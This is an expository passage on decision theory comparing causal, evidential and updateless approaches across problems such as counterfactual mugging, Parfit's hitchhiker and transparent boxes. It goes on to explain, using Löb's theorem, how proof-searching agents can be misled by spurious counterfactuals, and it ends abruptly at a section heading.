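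Before the toss, CDT and EDT would both have favoured a commitment to pay. For CDT, the commitment causes Omega to predict payment, provided that the agent makes it before Omega predicts. For EDT, it is good evidence that Omega will do so. Either agent would give up almost $4,950 for the chance to bind itself. It could, for example, sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refuses Omega, after which even a CDT agent would hand over the $100. Nesov closed off this escape by having the agent learn of the game only after the toss. He also stipulated that the offer never recurs, and that the coin is deterministic, so there is no sizeable set of parallel worlds in which another version of the agent collects the $10,000. (If an unknown digit of pi replaces the coin, the answer also depends on how much mathematics the agent takes as given.)

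A symmetrical variant removes luck from the problem. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other result. An agent that always pays gains $9,900, and one that always refuses gains nothing. CDT refuses, because paying now has no effect on what the agent would have done had the coin landed the other way. This is good evidence that ignoring unrealised cases can lose an agent money, but it doesn't settle the original problem, where half of the agents willing to pay lose $100.

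One of Nesov's readers invented Omega's opposite, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Let p be the prior probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega. A policy of paying Omega then gains $4,950(1 − p) on average and a policy of refusing gains $10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. Other readers replied that No-mega stops mattering once Omega has appeared. A UDT agent can't use this reply, because doing so would mean updating on Omega's appearance. It pays only if its prior gave enough weight to predictors who reward payment.

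### Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a traveller without money is dying of thirst in the desert. A driver who is an excellent judge of character will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her $1,000 on arrival, and she cannot enforce payment. Suppose the traveller values his life at $1,000,000 and cares only about himself, and the driver judges correctly with probability q. A policy of paying is worth 999,000q and a policy of refusing 1,000,000(1 − q), so paying is better if q exceeds about 0.50025.

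Once in town, a CDT agent refuses to pay because it is already safe and paying would only cost it $1,000. An EDT agent also refuses, because it already knows that the driver rescued it and paying would give it no further evidence of that. A driver who predicts well foresees both refusals and leaves both agents in the desert. A UDT agent pays, and this verdict is easier to accept than paying Omega, since almost everyone who reaches the cash machine is alive because he was going to pay.

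The transparent version of Newcomb's problem has a similar structure, with the sight of a full box in place of safe arrival. Its verdict depends on which observation the predictor considers. Demski (2026), in *Coherent Care*, notes that the predictor might ask what the agent would do on seeing the large box full, on seeing it empty, or both. With an infallible predictor, $1,000 in the small box and a possible $1,000,000 in the large one, the four policies earn:

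| Response to full box / to empty box | Predictor considers the full box | Predictor considers the empty box | Predictor requires one-boxing in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| one / one | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| one / both | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| both / one | $0 | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| both / both | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If the predictor considers how the agent would respond to a full box, UDT takes only the large box when it is full. The agent's response to an empty box then affects the payoff only if the predictor errs, in which case taking both boxes is better by $1,000. If the predictor instead considers how the agent would respond to an empty box, the best policy is to leave the small box when the large one is empty and take both when it is full. An agent with this policy would get nothing if it saw an empty box, but it would see one only if the predictor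 erred. The same policy is the worst of the four under the other two rules.

CDT and EDT agents take both boxes whatever they see, and collect $1,000 under every rule. Defenders of EDT therefore can't use the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument against CDT here, because EDT agents earn no more than CDT agents.

The verdicts on all the cases so far are:

| Problem | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes | one box | one box |
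| Smoking lesion | smoke | abstain, unless the tickle defence works | smoke, if only logical dependence counts |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Button game | depends on what it expects of its other turn | depends on how alike it thinks its turns are | green both times (UDT 1.1) |
| Absent-minded driver | keeps to a 2/3 chance of continuing if it already plans that | may abandon the 2/3 plan | continue with probability 2/3 |
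| Counterfactual mugging | refuse | refuse | pay |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | refuse | refuse | pay |
| Transparent boxes, predictor considers the full box | both boxes | both boxes | one box if full, both if empty |
| Transparent boxes, predictor considers the empty box | both boxes | both boxes | both boxes if full, one if empty |

### The argument from dynamic consistency

An agent is dynamically consistent if its later choices agree with the plan it judged best earlier. The main argument for UDT is that a rational agent should have this property. It runs as follows:

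1. Before it observes anything, the agent can rank policies by its prior, and one of them comes out best.
2. Observations give the agent information but do not change what it values.
3. If an agent's values stay the same, and nothing happens that its best plan did not provide for, it should carry out that plan.
4. In problems such as counterfactual mugging, an agent that updates and then picks the best remaining act departs from the plan.

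It follows that a rational agent does not always update and then pick the best remaining act. It does what the best policy prescribes.

Nobody disputes that the plan and the act conflict, since this follows from arithmetic. The claim that the agent can rank policies in advance needs qualifying, because Nesov's agent did not know about the game before the toss. The plan it "judged best" must therefore mean the plan it would have judged best if it had considered the game, and the agent has less reason to follow such a plan than one it actually made.

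Someone can also deny that the agent's values stay the same. Perhaps it wants money in the actual world. Before the toss, it cares about both outcomes because either might be actual, but after the coin lands heads, it cares only about that outcome. Its earlier and later selves then resemble two people with different interests, and the later one has no obvious reason to do what suited the earlier one.

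Most of the dispute concerns the demand that the agent carry out its plan. Soares and Fallenstein defend this demand by comparing what the two kinds of agent can do. An agent that selects policies can always choose the policy of responding to each observation as an updating agent would, but an updating agent can't always imitate the best policy. Selecting policies therefore never does worse than updating, as judged by the prior, and sometimes does better.

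An EDT agent is also open to extortion. Suppose a trading program that uses EDT assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts perfectly how the program will respond to a demand for $100 million. She sends the demand only if there is no scandal and the program will pay, or if there is a scandal and it won't, and she explains this rule in her message. The program reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while if it refuses, there is one and it loses $150 million, so it pays.

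Under the prior, a policy of paying costs an average of 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million. A policy of refusing costs an average of only 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million, and the program bears this expected cost of a scandal under either policy. The EDT agent would have chosen to refuse if it had decided before the message arrived. CDT refuses even after the message arrives, since paying cannot affect whether the scandal occurred. But it pays in a companion case, where a blackmailer releases a damaging virus only if she predicts that the agent will pay to stop it.

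Another argument against CDT starts from the principle behind the simplest case for two-boxing, that one should not choose an act if one knows that some identifiable alternative would leave one better off. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz discusses Arif Ahmed's claim that whatever supports this principle also supports extending it to sequences of choices. CDT violates the extended principle in Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance example, so Ahmed concludes that the original principle has lost its motivation. If he is wrong and the original principle stands, UDT has a problem, because an agent that pays Omega after heads knows that refusing would leave it $100 better off.

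### The best policy and the best act

Schwarz thinks the past cannot matter in this way. *On Functional Decision Theory*, based on his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, is about FDT, but his main objection applies equally to UDT. Suppose a blackmailer could ruin you by revealing a secret but will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer predicts people's behavior very well but not perfectly, and you will never be in such a position again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse seldom receive such threats. Schwarz calls this recommendation insane. He writes that "not being blackmailed isn't on the table," since the threat has already arrived.

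Some defenders reply that the agent's choice happens in more than one place. *Notes on "Can you control the past"* suggests that a person can control whatever follows any run of their decision algorithm, including a run inside a predictor's model long before they act. On this view, the choice is partly made before the blackmailer sends the threat. One of Schwarz's readers went further and argued that someone facing the threat might exist only as a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's mind. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. His reply is fair if the agent is equally certain, but an agent that isn't has a reason to refuse even if it updates, because it might be the simulation.

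Schwarz also questions whether FDT agents do better. Among agents already facing blackmail or already looking at the transparent boxes, those that follow CDT do better, whatever the boxes contain. Over whole lives, FDT agents may do better because they are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent should count these effects, but even then, someone might set out to punish followers of FDT. The usual response is that such a problem is unfair, meaning that its payoffs depend on how the agent reasons and not just on what it does or would do. Every decision theory fails if someone punishes its followers for following it. Schwarz doubts that this notion of fairness is neutral, since causal theorists can complain that Newcomb's problem is itself unfair because its payoff depends on box contents that the agent can't control.

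Schwarz would instead get the good results by changing what the agent wants. A proud agent that would rather suffer than give in will refuse blackmail under CDT, and twins who care about each other's prison sentences will cooperate. These benefits may well explain why people evolved pride and sympathy. But changing what the agent wants gives it different goals, whereas the defenders of UDT want to know how it can achieve the goals it already has. The change also doesn't help with the transparent boxes, where Schwarz's agent would still take both. He thinks such situations practically never arise.

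Schwarz's most awkward example concerns procreation. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. A UDT agent would reason the same way if its prior did not assume that it exists. One reader objected that if the correlation between generations is perfect, the story needs an endless line of ancestors, because a first ancestor would have no such reason to have children. Schwarz replied that he had imagined an imperfect correlation and could see no statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in that version.

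MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, raises the objection with a higher-stakes case. He proposes a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent that is certain of each act's outcome should choose the act with the highest utility. To show that FDT violates it, he describes a choice between two open boxes. Taking the right one costs $100. The left one is free but contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that it would take the right one, and she left a note saying so. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction. FDT recommends taking the left box, even though the agent can see the bomb in it.

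UDT agrees if the simulation included the note and the agent would accept a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death to save $100. Let D be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad as burning to death. A policy of taking the left box has an expected cost of D/10²⁴, and one of taking the right box costs about $100. The left box is better if D is less than 10²⁶ dollars. An agent that considers such a death worse than any loss of money would take the right box under UDT as well.

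Defenders compare MacAskill's objection to criticising a good gambling strategy because it sometimes loses. An agent disposed to take the left box will almost certainly save $100 and never see a bomb. The comparison describes the policy accurately, but a gambler bets before learning the result, whereas this agent can see the bomb before choosing. The comparison therefore works only for someone who already accepts that the agent should stick to the policy.

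MacAskill himself thinks the two sides are evaluating different things, since one can evaluate characters, dispositions or decision procedures as well as acts. On the view he calls global CDT, defecting against one's twin may be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. Likewise, paying in counterfactual mugging would be a mistake that it is good to be disposed to make. On this account, UDT correctly identifies the best policy and CDT the best act, so they don't contradict each other. But someone deciding whether to hand over the $100 still has to either pay or refuse, and global CDT offers two standards that favour opposite choices.

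MacAskill's other objections concern the link between choice and prediction. A predictor might forecast one-boxing only because the agent is Scottish, and Scots tend to take one box while the English tend to take two. She isn't running the agent's algorithm, so FDT would apparently treat the link as a mere correlation and take both boxes. He adds that one could turn a simple physical cause into a sophisticated predictor by tiny steps, and FDT's advice would have to change at some arbitrary point. It is also unclear when two physical systems run the same algorithm. Suppose a foreign calculator displays a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It is either computing something different or using a different notation, and MacAskill thinks no further fact determines which. These objections threaten any version of UDT that relies on logical dependence. A version that uses ordinary conditional probabilities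 can treat the Scottish statistics as evidence, but it then has to answer the standard objections to EDT.

### Commitment and resolute choice

Paying may also appeal because it feels like loyalty to one's past self. On this view, CDT or EDT may be right about which act is rational, but it is sensible to make one general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who succeeds in this will pay the driver, pay Omega and even take the box with the bomb. They can hold that they are bound to perform these acts without claiming that the acts are rational in themselves.

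This makes UDT's verdicts much less strange. It also fits an example from the comments on Nesov's post. A lottery with a $10,000 prize has two $100 tickets left, one of which must win. You aren't home, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Many people would feel that they owe Bob $100, since the ticket had an expected value of $5,000 when he bought it. Other commenters pointed out that you will see Bob again and want favours from him in future, unlike Omega.

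This account is weak because it covers only agents that have made the commitment. Nesov's agent hears about the game too late to commit to paying in it. If it also never made a general commitment, this account gives it no reason to pay, but UDT still recommends paying. A CDT agent also has no reason to extend its commitment to predictions already made, which matters when agents can rewrite their own decision rules.

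Philosophers have debated similar ideas under the name of resolute choice. Edward McClennen argued that it can be rational to carry out a plan even when abandoning it looks better at the time. He contrasted the resolute agent with a sophisticated one, which foresees that it will be tempted and picks the best plan it can trust itself to follow. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a sophisticated CDT agent foresees that it won't pay and looks for a way to bind itself. A resolute agent simply decides in the desert to pay and then does so.

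McClennen's agent follows a plan that it actually adopted. Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, published in 2010, is closer to UDT because it recommends acting as one would have bound oneself to act, even if one never had the chance. Soares and Fallenstein describe Meacham's procedure as similar to Dai's and trace the idea of choosing whole policies to David Gauthier's work in 1994. They also cite a 2004 paper by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne that applied the idea to a problem with infinitely many decisions. Schwarz faulted Yudkowsky and Soares for not mentioning Gauthier or Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory. Academic philosophy therefore has close counterparts to UDT's policy of not updating, but most of them lack its idea that the agent's choice fixes the output of every copy of its algorithm.

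### Advice to an agent and design of an agent

Demski wrote *Coherent Care* with friends in mind who do not see the appeal of UDT. He wanted to show that policies and acts are not simply separate subjects, each with its own correct theory. His argument begins with what counts as a decision problem.

A theorist who gives advice imagines a person with certain beliefs, values and available acts, and recommends one of the acts. Demski calls this combination a decision-point. A designer instead builds a decision procedure, which assigns an act to every decision-point, and tests how well it does. For the designer, a decision problem is a function that takes a procedure and returns a world, possibly with some randomness. The function may call the procedure at several decision-points, including hypothetical ones, but it may not read the procedure's code. The earlier program for Newcomb's problem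 has this form.

The designer's definition lets us check whether a procedure fits a problem. Demski calls a problem calibrated for a procedure if the beliefs the problem supplies match what happens when the procedure runs in it. In the version he prefers, each call to the procedure comes with an observation o. The agent's probabilities must equal P(· | o), where P is the distribution over worlds that the problem produces with this procedure inside it. If o has probability zero, the agent's probabilities can be anything.

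The smoking lesion fails this test for CDT. Suppose that 20% of people have the lesion, and that 80% of them smoke, compared with 20% of everyone else. Half of all smokers then have the lesion, but only about 6% of non-smokers do. If the population instead consisted of CDT agents that enjoy smoking, all of them would smoke, so only 20% of smokers would have the lesion and smoking would be no evidence of it. A CDT agent that knows how it decides must therefore either disbelieve the original statistics or conclude that they don't apply to agents like itself. Demski infers that the case can't show how CDT performs, and that we can fairly compare two procedures only on a problem that is calibrated for both. He usually, but not always, counts it in a procedure's favour if a troublesome problem cannot arise for it.

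The transparent boxes problem passes the test because one can run it with any procedure and observe the outcome. Counterfactual mugging also passes. When the coin lands tails, Omega consults the procedure about a result that didn't occur, which this kind of calibration allows.

Lewis resisted a requirement of this sort in 1981. He granted that an agent with full self-knowledge might never face a Newcomb problem, but thought that decision theory should also advise agents that are only partly rational. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* offers some support for the idea behind the tickle defence. It describes deliberation in which agents break the correlation between act and state by examining their own beliefs and desires. Demski replies to Lewis that a designer does not add flaws on purpose, and that even an agent with poor introspection should eventually learn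 how it behaves. He concedes that real agents can be badly mistaken about their circumstances, and he treats calibration as a stand-in for a proper theory of how agents learn.

He also considers a stricter kind of calibration, which favours updating. It requires the agent's whole state of belief to be accurate across all the occasions on which it occurs, including those that a predictor only imagines. An agent that seems to see a full box must then allow that Omega may only be imagining it. In counterfactual mugging, Omega consults the agent once on heads, for real, and once on tails, hypothetically. The agent should therefore give each possibility a probability of one half when it hears the request. Paying loses $100 if the request is real and gains $10,000 if it is hypothetical, an average gain of $4,950. Even a CDT agent would pay if it cares about the real agent's winnings.

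Demski prefers the looser kind because it seems to cover more problems, although he says he could come to see the two as equally general. If one accepts it and judges procedures by their average performance, UDT is optimal, and the advice to take both transparent boxes is worse advice rather than the answer to a different question. But this conclusion depends heavily on using average performance as the standard. Schwarz would rather score a theory at each decision point, however the agent came to be there, and nothing in the definition of calibration rules that out.

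Demski has another argument for readers who are not designing anything. He thinks the parts of an agent, like an animal's organs and behaviour, generally work together for common purposes, so good advice should not set one part against another. But he allows for an agent that treats the result of the coin toss as bearing on what it should care about. Such an agent could refuse Omega without inner conflict because it wants to do well only in the real world. He says he has not fully worked out this picture, which amounts to rejecting the premise that observations leave the agent's values unchanged.

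Demski concedes that UDT has a drawback. EDT can work from the decision-point alone, and CDT needs only causal information in addition. UDT needs a prior, which the decision problem does not supply. Each calibrated problem has an optimal updateless procedure, but no single procedure is optimal for all of them. An agent whose prior favours No-mega will refuse Omega, and nothing in the problem shows that it is wrong. The drawback is small for agents that come with a prior anyway, as most Bayesian models do. It is greater if the agent's basic concepts change as it learns, because its old prior may not cover the things it now has to decide about. Demski suggests supplying the prior alongside the agent's current beliefs. That still leaves open what the prior should contain, including which mathematical truths.

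One reader found a small mistake in Demski's example. The predictor considers what the agent would do on seeing the large box full, yet Demski says UDT would leave the small box when the large one is empty. The reader correctly objected that an agent who sees the large box empty under this rule should take both boxes. Demski's conclusion applies if the predictor instead considers what the agent would do on seeing the large box empty, and his argument about calibration works equally well in that version.

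Another reader had the opposite intuition, that Newcomb's problem is defective and the lesion problem is not. A lesion might produce a strong urge that people can sometimes resist, which leaves the agent a genuine choice. But if an honest predictor is infallible, an agent in front of a full box can't take both boxes, so two-boxing should not be among its options. Allowing the predictor a small chance of error answers this second point, because a two-boxer will then occasionally find the box full. In the lesion problem, the tickle defence applies to any urge the agent can notice. The agent still has a genuine choice, but once it has noticed the urge, its choice gives it no further evidence about the lesion, and that evidence was supposed to make EDT abstain.

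## How knowing its own choice misleads a proof-searching agent

Every UDT verdict so far depends on M, the "mathematical intuition" whose workings Dai left unexplained. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), the programmer Vladimir Slepnev replaced M with an exact procedure in which the agent searches for formal proofs about its own program and the program that represents the world. This let people prove theorems about UDT agents, and they found that some of these agents take five dollars when they could have taken ten, because of what they can prove about their own choice.

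### Replacing intuition with proofs

In Slepnev's model, nothing is uncertain. The world is a deterministic program U that returns a utility, and somewhere inside it runs a deterministic program A, the agent, that returns an action. A can read the source code of both. It looks for proofs of sentences of the form

if A() = a, then U() = u

for different actions a and utilities u. Once it has gone through every proof up to a fixed length, it takes the action that goes with the highest u it has found. The proofs can use Peano arithmetic, the standard formal system for the whole numbers, which can express any claim about what a program returns. In Newcomb's problem, two short proofs from the world's code show that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000, so the agent takes one box.

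In *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), Nesov explained why the seemingly simpler method of replacing each call to A in the world's code with a constant action, running the program, and keeping the best constant fails. Suppose the predictor runs a program A2 that always returns the same output as A but has quite different code. Replacing A with a constant doesn't change the prediction, so two-boxing comes out $1,000 better, as it does for CDT. A proof-searching agent can instead prove that A2() = A(), and therefore that one-boxing yields the million. It takes account of whatever it can prove to follow from its action, which gives it a test for dependence that Dai's version lacked.

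Requiring M to be truthful would not have been enough. One of Slepnev's readers imagined a world where action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5, and a module that is almost certain of two statements, "if A() = 1, then U() = 1" and "if A() = 2, then U() = 5". The agent takes action 2, which makes both statements true, the first because its condition, A() = 1, is false. Someone replied that such a module can be "100% truthful and evil at the same time", since a true statement need not be provable.

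Slepnev's agent also relies on conditionals with false premises, because a deterministic program returns only one output. But the highest figure it finds has to be correct, because the agent acts on that conditional and so makes its "if" part true. Acting this way also keeps the agent from ruling out any of its own actions too early. If it could prove that it won't take both boxes, it could prove in another line or two that taking both boxes yields a billion dollars, because in arithmetic a conditional is provable whenever its "if" part is refutable. The agent would then take both boxes, and the first proof's conclusion would be false. If the axioms are sound, no such proof is short enough to leave room for the extra lines.

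### The limit on proof length

This protection depends on the agent finishing its search before it chooses, so the search needs a limit. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev called the limit a "magic constant" that nobody can derive from the universe's program alone. For any limit, someone can write a world in which the shortest proof of the best action's payoff exceeds it, and the agent then settles for an action whose payoff it could prove. Raising the limit quickly increases the computation required, because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length. Slepnev accepted that the method was impractical, but he wanted to show that an agent can know its own code perfectly and still compare different actions.

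An agent without a length limit needs another rule for when to stop. It could stop once it has found one utility for each action, but it would then compare the first figures it found instead of the highest. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem it first finds a proof of "if I take one box, I get nothing". It takes both boxes, and the sentence is true because the agent does not take one box. The agent with a length limit would have kept searching and found the figure of $1,000,000.

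Slepnev called such sentences "silly" counterfactuals, but they are now usually called spurious counterfactuals. A spurious counterfactual is a provable sentence "if I do a, the utility is u" that holds only because the agent provably does not do a. It is not obvious that the agent will ever prove one, because the proof needs the fact that the agent rejects a, and the agent may reject a only because it has found the proof. A theorem from the 1950s shows how such a proof is possible despite this apparent circularity.

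### Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic can express claims about its own proofs. If every sentence and every proof has a code number, then "there is a proof of P" becomes a claim about numbers, which logicians write as □P. Anyone who trusts arithmetic believes that if P is provable, then P is true. One might expect arithmetic to prove this about each of its own sentences, but it almost never can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P" only when it already proves P. This is Löb's theorem. With ⊢ for "Peano arithmetic proves", it reads:

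if ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P.

In 1952, Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is provable" is in fact provable. Martin Löb found his theorem while answering that question. The sentence is provable, because the equivalence lets arithmetic prove that the sentence is true if it is provable, as the theorem requires.

The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* introduces the proof with a bogus argument for Santa Claus. It uses a sentence S that reads "if S is true, there is a Santa Claus". Assume that S is true. Then the conditional holds and so does its "if" part, so Santa Claus exists. We have now derived his existence from the truth of S, which is just what S requires, so S is true and Santa Claus exists. Arithmetic escapes this paradox because it cannot define truth for its own sentences, but it can define provability. Löb's proof therefore uses a sentence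 S that is provably equivalent to "if S is provable, then P":

1. Suppose S is provable. Then arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then P". It also proves that S is provable, because it can check any proof that exists. So it proves P. This gives □S → □P.
2. The theorem assumes that □P → P. Together with step 1, this gives □S → P.
3. S is equivalent to □S → P, so we have proved S.
4. Since arithmetic proves S, it also proves □S. By step 2, it proves P.

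All of this reasoning can be formalized in arithmetic. The theorem doesn't make every statement provable, because arithmetic usually can't prove the assumption □P → P. For example, if P is "0 = 1", the assumption is equivalent to the statement that arithmetic is consistent, which arithmetic can't prove if it is consistent.

The assumption of Löb's theorem is easier to satisfy when P describes an agent that acts on proofs. Finding a proof about what such an agent will do can change what it does, whereas finding a proof of most sentences doesn't affect whether they are true. If the agent's code ensures that a proof of "I take the $5" would lead it to take the $5, arithmetic can prove this from the code, and by Löb's theorem it can then prove "I take the $5".

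### Five dollars or ten

Benson-Tilsen works through the simplest example in *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014). The agent gets a utility of 5 if it takes a $5 note and 10 if it takes a $10 note. There is no predictor, and a well-behaved agent should obviously take the $10. The agent knows its own code and the universe's, searches for a proof of the utility each action yields, and takes the action with the higher proven utility. In the table, "A = 5" means the agent takes the $5, and "U = 5" means it gets a utility of 5.

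| Line | What Peano arithmetic proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A = 5 → U = 5 | This follows from the universe's code |
| 2 | □(A = 5 → U = 5) | Arithmetic can check the proof of line 1 |
| 3 (∗) | The agent finds the proof of "A = 5 → U = 5" | The agent's search order |
| 4 | □(A = 5) → □(A = 5) | Every sentence implies itself |
| 5 | □(A = 5) → □(A ≠ 10) | The agent takes only one note |
| 6 | □(A = 5) → □(A = 10 → U = 0) | A conditional is provable if its "if" part is refutable |
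| 7 (∗) | □(A = 5) → the agent finds the proof of "A = 10 → U = 0" | The agent's search order |
| 8 | □(A = 5) → A = 5 | The agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5 |
| 9 | A = 5 | Löb's theorem, applied to line 8 |

If arithmetic is sound, the agent does take the $5, even though "A = 10 → U = 10" is just as easy to prove as line 1. The derivation never uses the payoff for taking the $10 note, so it would work equally well if that note were worth a million dollars.

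The two lines marked (∗) go from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds it", where "finds" means that the agent uses that proof's value in its comparison. Line 3 requires that the agent does not first come across another value for the $5, such as 0. Line 7 requires that the agent reaches a proof of "A = 10 → U = 0", if one exists, before any proof that gives the $10 a different value. Both points can be proved in arithmetic only if the agent's source code shows enough about the order of its search.

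Benson-Tilsen gives an agent this knowledge with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that always answers correctly whether Peano arithmetic proves a given sentence. The agent goes through the possible utilities of each action in an order fixed by its code and records the first one for which the oracle answers yes. Suppose it starts with a utility of 5 for the $5 note and a utility of 0 for the $10 note. If "A = 5" is provable, the oracle answers yes to both, so the agent records 5 and 0 and takes the $5. Peano arithmetic can prove this implication, so both marked lines hold and the agent takes the $5. If the agent had started with a utility of 10 for the $10 note, the oracle would have answered yes and the agent would have taken the $10.

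Without knowing the search order, we can't take the argument past line 6. The lines up to that point show that if "A = 5" is provable, there is a proof that the $10 note yields 0. But there is also the ordinary proof that it yields 10, and an agent that finds the ordinary proof first will take the $10. Arithmetic therefore cannot prove that if "A = 5" is provable, then A = 5, so Löb's theorem does not apply. The marked lines also cannot hold for every agent, because we could then swap the two notes throughout the table and prove that the same agent also takes the $10, which would make arithmetic inconsistent.

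The agent with the oracle is misled by a specific kind of self-knowledge. It stops at the first provable figure for each action and can work out in advance which figure that will be. Slepnev's original agent also had its own source code, but it avoided the trap because it compared every figure it found within its limit.

### A valid proof from a hostile source

Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) shows that an agent can still fall into the trap when a separate program searches for proofs and the agent only checks them. Checking a proof is mechanical, so one can normally accept a valid proof even from an untrustworthy source, but doing so isn't safe for this agent. Slepnev credits the logician Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT, and wrote the example because others had asked for a formal version.

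```
def U():
    return 5 if A(Q()) == 1 else 10

def A(P):
    for a in actions:
        if P proves best(a):
            return a
    choose by some other method
```

An agent A receives a proof P from a program Q. The payoff is 5 if the agent takes action 1 and 10 if it takes any other action. For an action a, best(a) is the claim that, for a specific number u, the payoff is u if A(Q()) = a and at most u otherwise. If P is a valid proof of best(a) for some action a, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it works the problem out for itself. The proof comes from a program because a proof can't be long enough to contain a full description of the agent reading it, but a sentence can refer to "whatever Q returns" without spelling it out.

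The hostile source writes Q so that it searches for a proof of this sentence, X:

A(Q()) = 1 implies U() = 5, and A(Q()) ≠ 1 implies U() ≤ 5.

Suppose X is provable. Then Q finds a proof and passes it to the agent, which verifies it and takes action 1. The universe returns 5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is also true, because its "if" part is false. So if X is provable, X is true. This reasoning can be formalized in arithmetic using the three programs' code, so X is provable by Löb's theorem. Q therefore finds a proof, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 5 instead of 10.

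Arithmetic also proves the matching sentence for action 2, that A(Q()) = 2 implies U() = 10 and A(Q()) ≠ 2 implies U() ≤ 10. This follows from the code of U alone, since U never returns more than 10. Each action can therefore be proved best by the agent's own criterion. The two proofs don't contradict each other, because the agent in fact takes action 1 and gets 5, which is consistent with both. Whoever supplies the proof can therefore determine the agent's action using only true statements.

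*Pitfalls with Proofs*, a later informal essay, describes a robot that is even easier to manipulate, because it obeys any proof that it will take a certain action. If a proof that it takes the $5 would make it take the $5, Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists. One reader correctly objected that a system that could prove "if P is provable, then P" for every P would be inconsistent, but the manipulator needs only one such sentence. The objection shows that the robot's code cannot guarantee obedience to proofs of two incompatible actions at once. Which action it takes will depend on which proof it sees.

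This can also happen without an enemy. Slepnev considers a version of the universe that has to finish a long calculation before it returns 10. The natural proof that action 2 is best becomes longer because it has to account for the calculation. The spurious proof for action 1 stays about the same length because it can ignore that branch of the program. If a designer tries to save time by having the agent start with the actions likely to have the shortest proofs, the agent may find the spurious proof first. If the long calculation returns 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof leads the agent to the right action, so a designer who tested the agent only on that universe would not notice the problem.

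### Why true conditionals can mislead

None of these agents makes a logical mistake. In the 5-and-10 problem, the agent relies on the sentence "if I take the $10, I get nothing", which is true in arithmetic because the agent does not take the $10. Its mistake is to use this sentence to predict what would happen if it took the $10. Benson-Tilsen calls the sentence's truth "seemingly an accident", because it doesn't come from any relationship between the universe and agents that take the $10. Someone certain she will take the $10 can still see that she would get $5 if she took the other note. The arithmetical "if" doesn't capture that judgement, because once she is certain to leave the $5, "if I take the $5, I get nothing" and "if I take the $5, I get a million" are both true.

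Spurious counterfactuals do harm by making good actions look bad. A spuriously low value leads the agent to avoid the action, which makes the conditional assigning that value vacuously true. A spurious value high enough to win the comparison would lead the agent to take the action, so the action would not be one that the agent provably rejects. LessWrong's entry *Spurious Counterfactuals* defines them as low evaluations that are provable only because they are self-fulfilling. Experience won't correct them, because an agent that takes the $5 gets exactly what it predicted and never sees what the $10 would have brought.

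To build an agent that doesn't stop at spurious proofs, a designer has to say what distinguishes them from other proofs, and Slepnev thought this was the hardest part of the problem. Readers of his 2011 post suggested two tests, one of which was to reject "if P, then Q" when the shortest way to prove it is to refute P or to prove Q outright. Slepnev replied that he could make an agent using this test fall into traps like the ones above by adjusting the formal system so that some proofs became longer than others. A guarantee of good behaviour would then depend on details of the proof system that have nothing to do with the decision.

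The other test was to accept only conditionals that the agent can prove without looking at its own code. This works for the 5-and-10 problem, where the universe's code gives the payoff of each note. Benson-Tilsen points out that when the payoff depends only on the action, one could evaluate an action by imagining a different program in the agent's place. But these methods give up the self-knowledge that UDT needs to recognise the agent's copies and predictors. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs A2, the agent has to examine its own code to prove that A2 will return the same output. An agent that ignores its own code will miss this and treat the forecast as fixed. However, the same self-knowledge can also lead to a proof that the agent won't take some action.

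Stalnaker's stricter "if" does not help much. In no possible world does a deterministic program with the same code and input return a different output, so his conditional is also automatically true. Soares and Fallenstein argue that a decision theory for agents that are part of their own environment needs an account of reasoning from impossible premises, and they treat proof search as one of two attempts to provide it. An agent can use proof search to reason reliably from an impossible premise only while it cannot prove that the premise is false. Nesov's chicken rule is designed to prevent such proofs by having the agent immediately take any action it can prove it won't take.

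## Blocking self-knowledge with the chicken rule

The chicken rule protects an agent from spurious counterfactuals by having it take any action it proves it won't take, which makes the proof's conclusion false. Slepnev called this "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Nesov had worked out the rule by April 2011. That December, Slepnev described an agent that combined the rule with an idealised proof search, and proved that the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

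### The three-step agent

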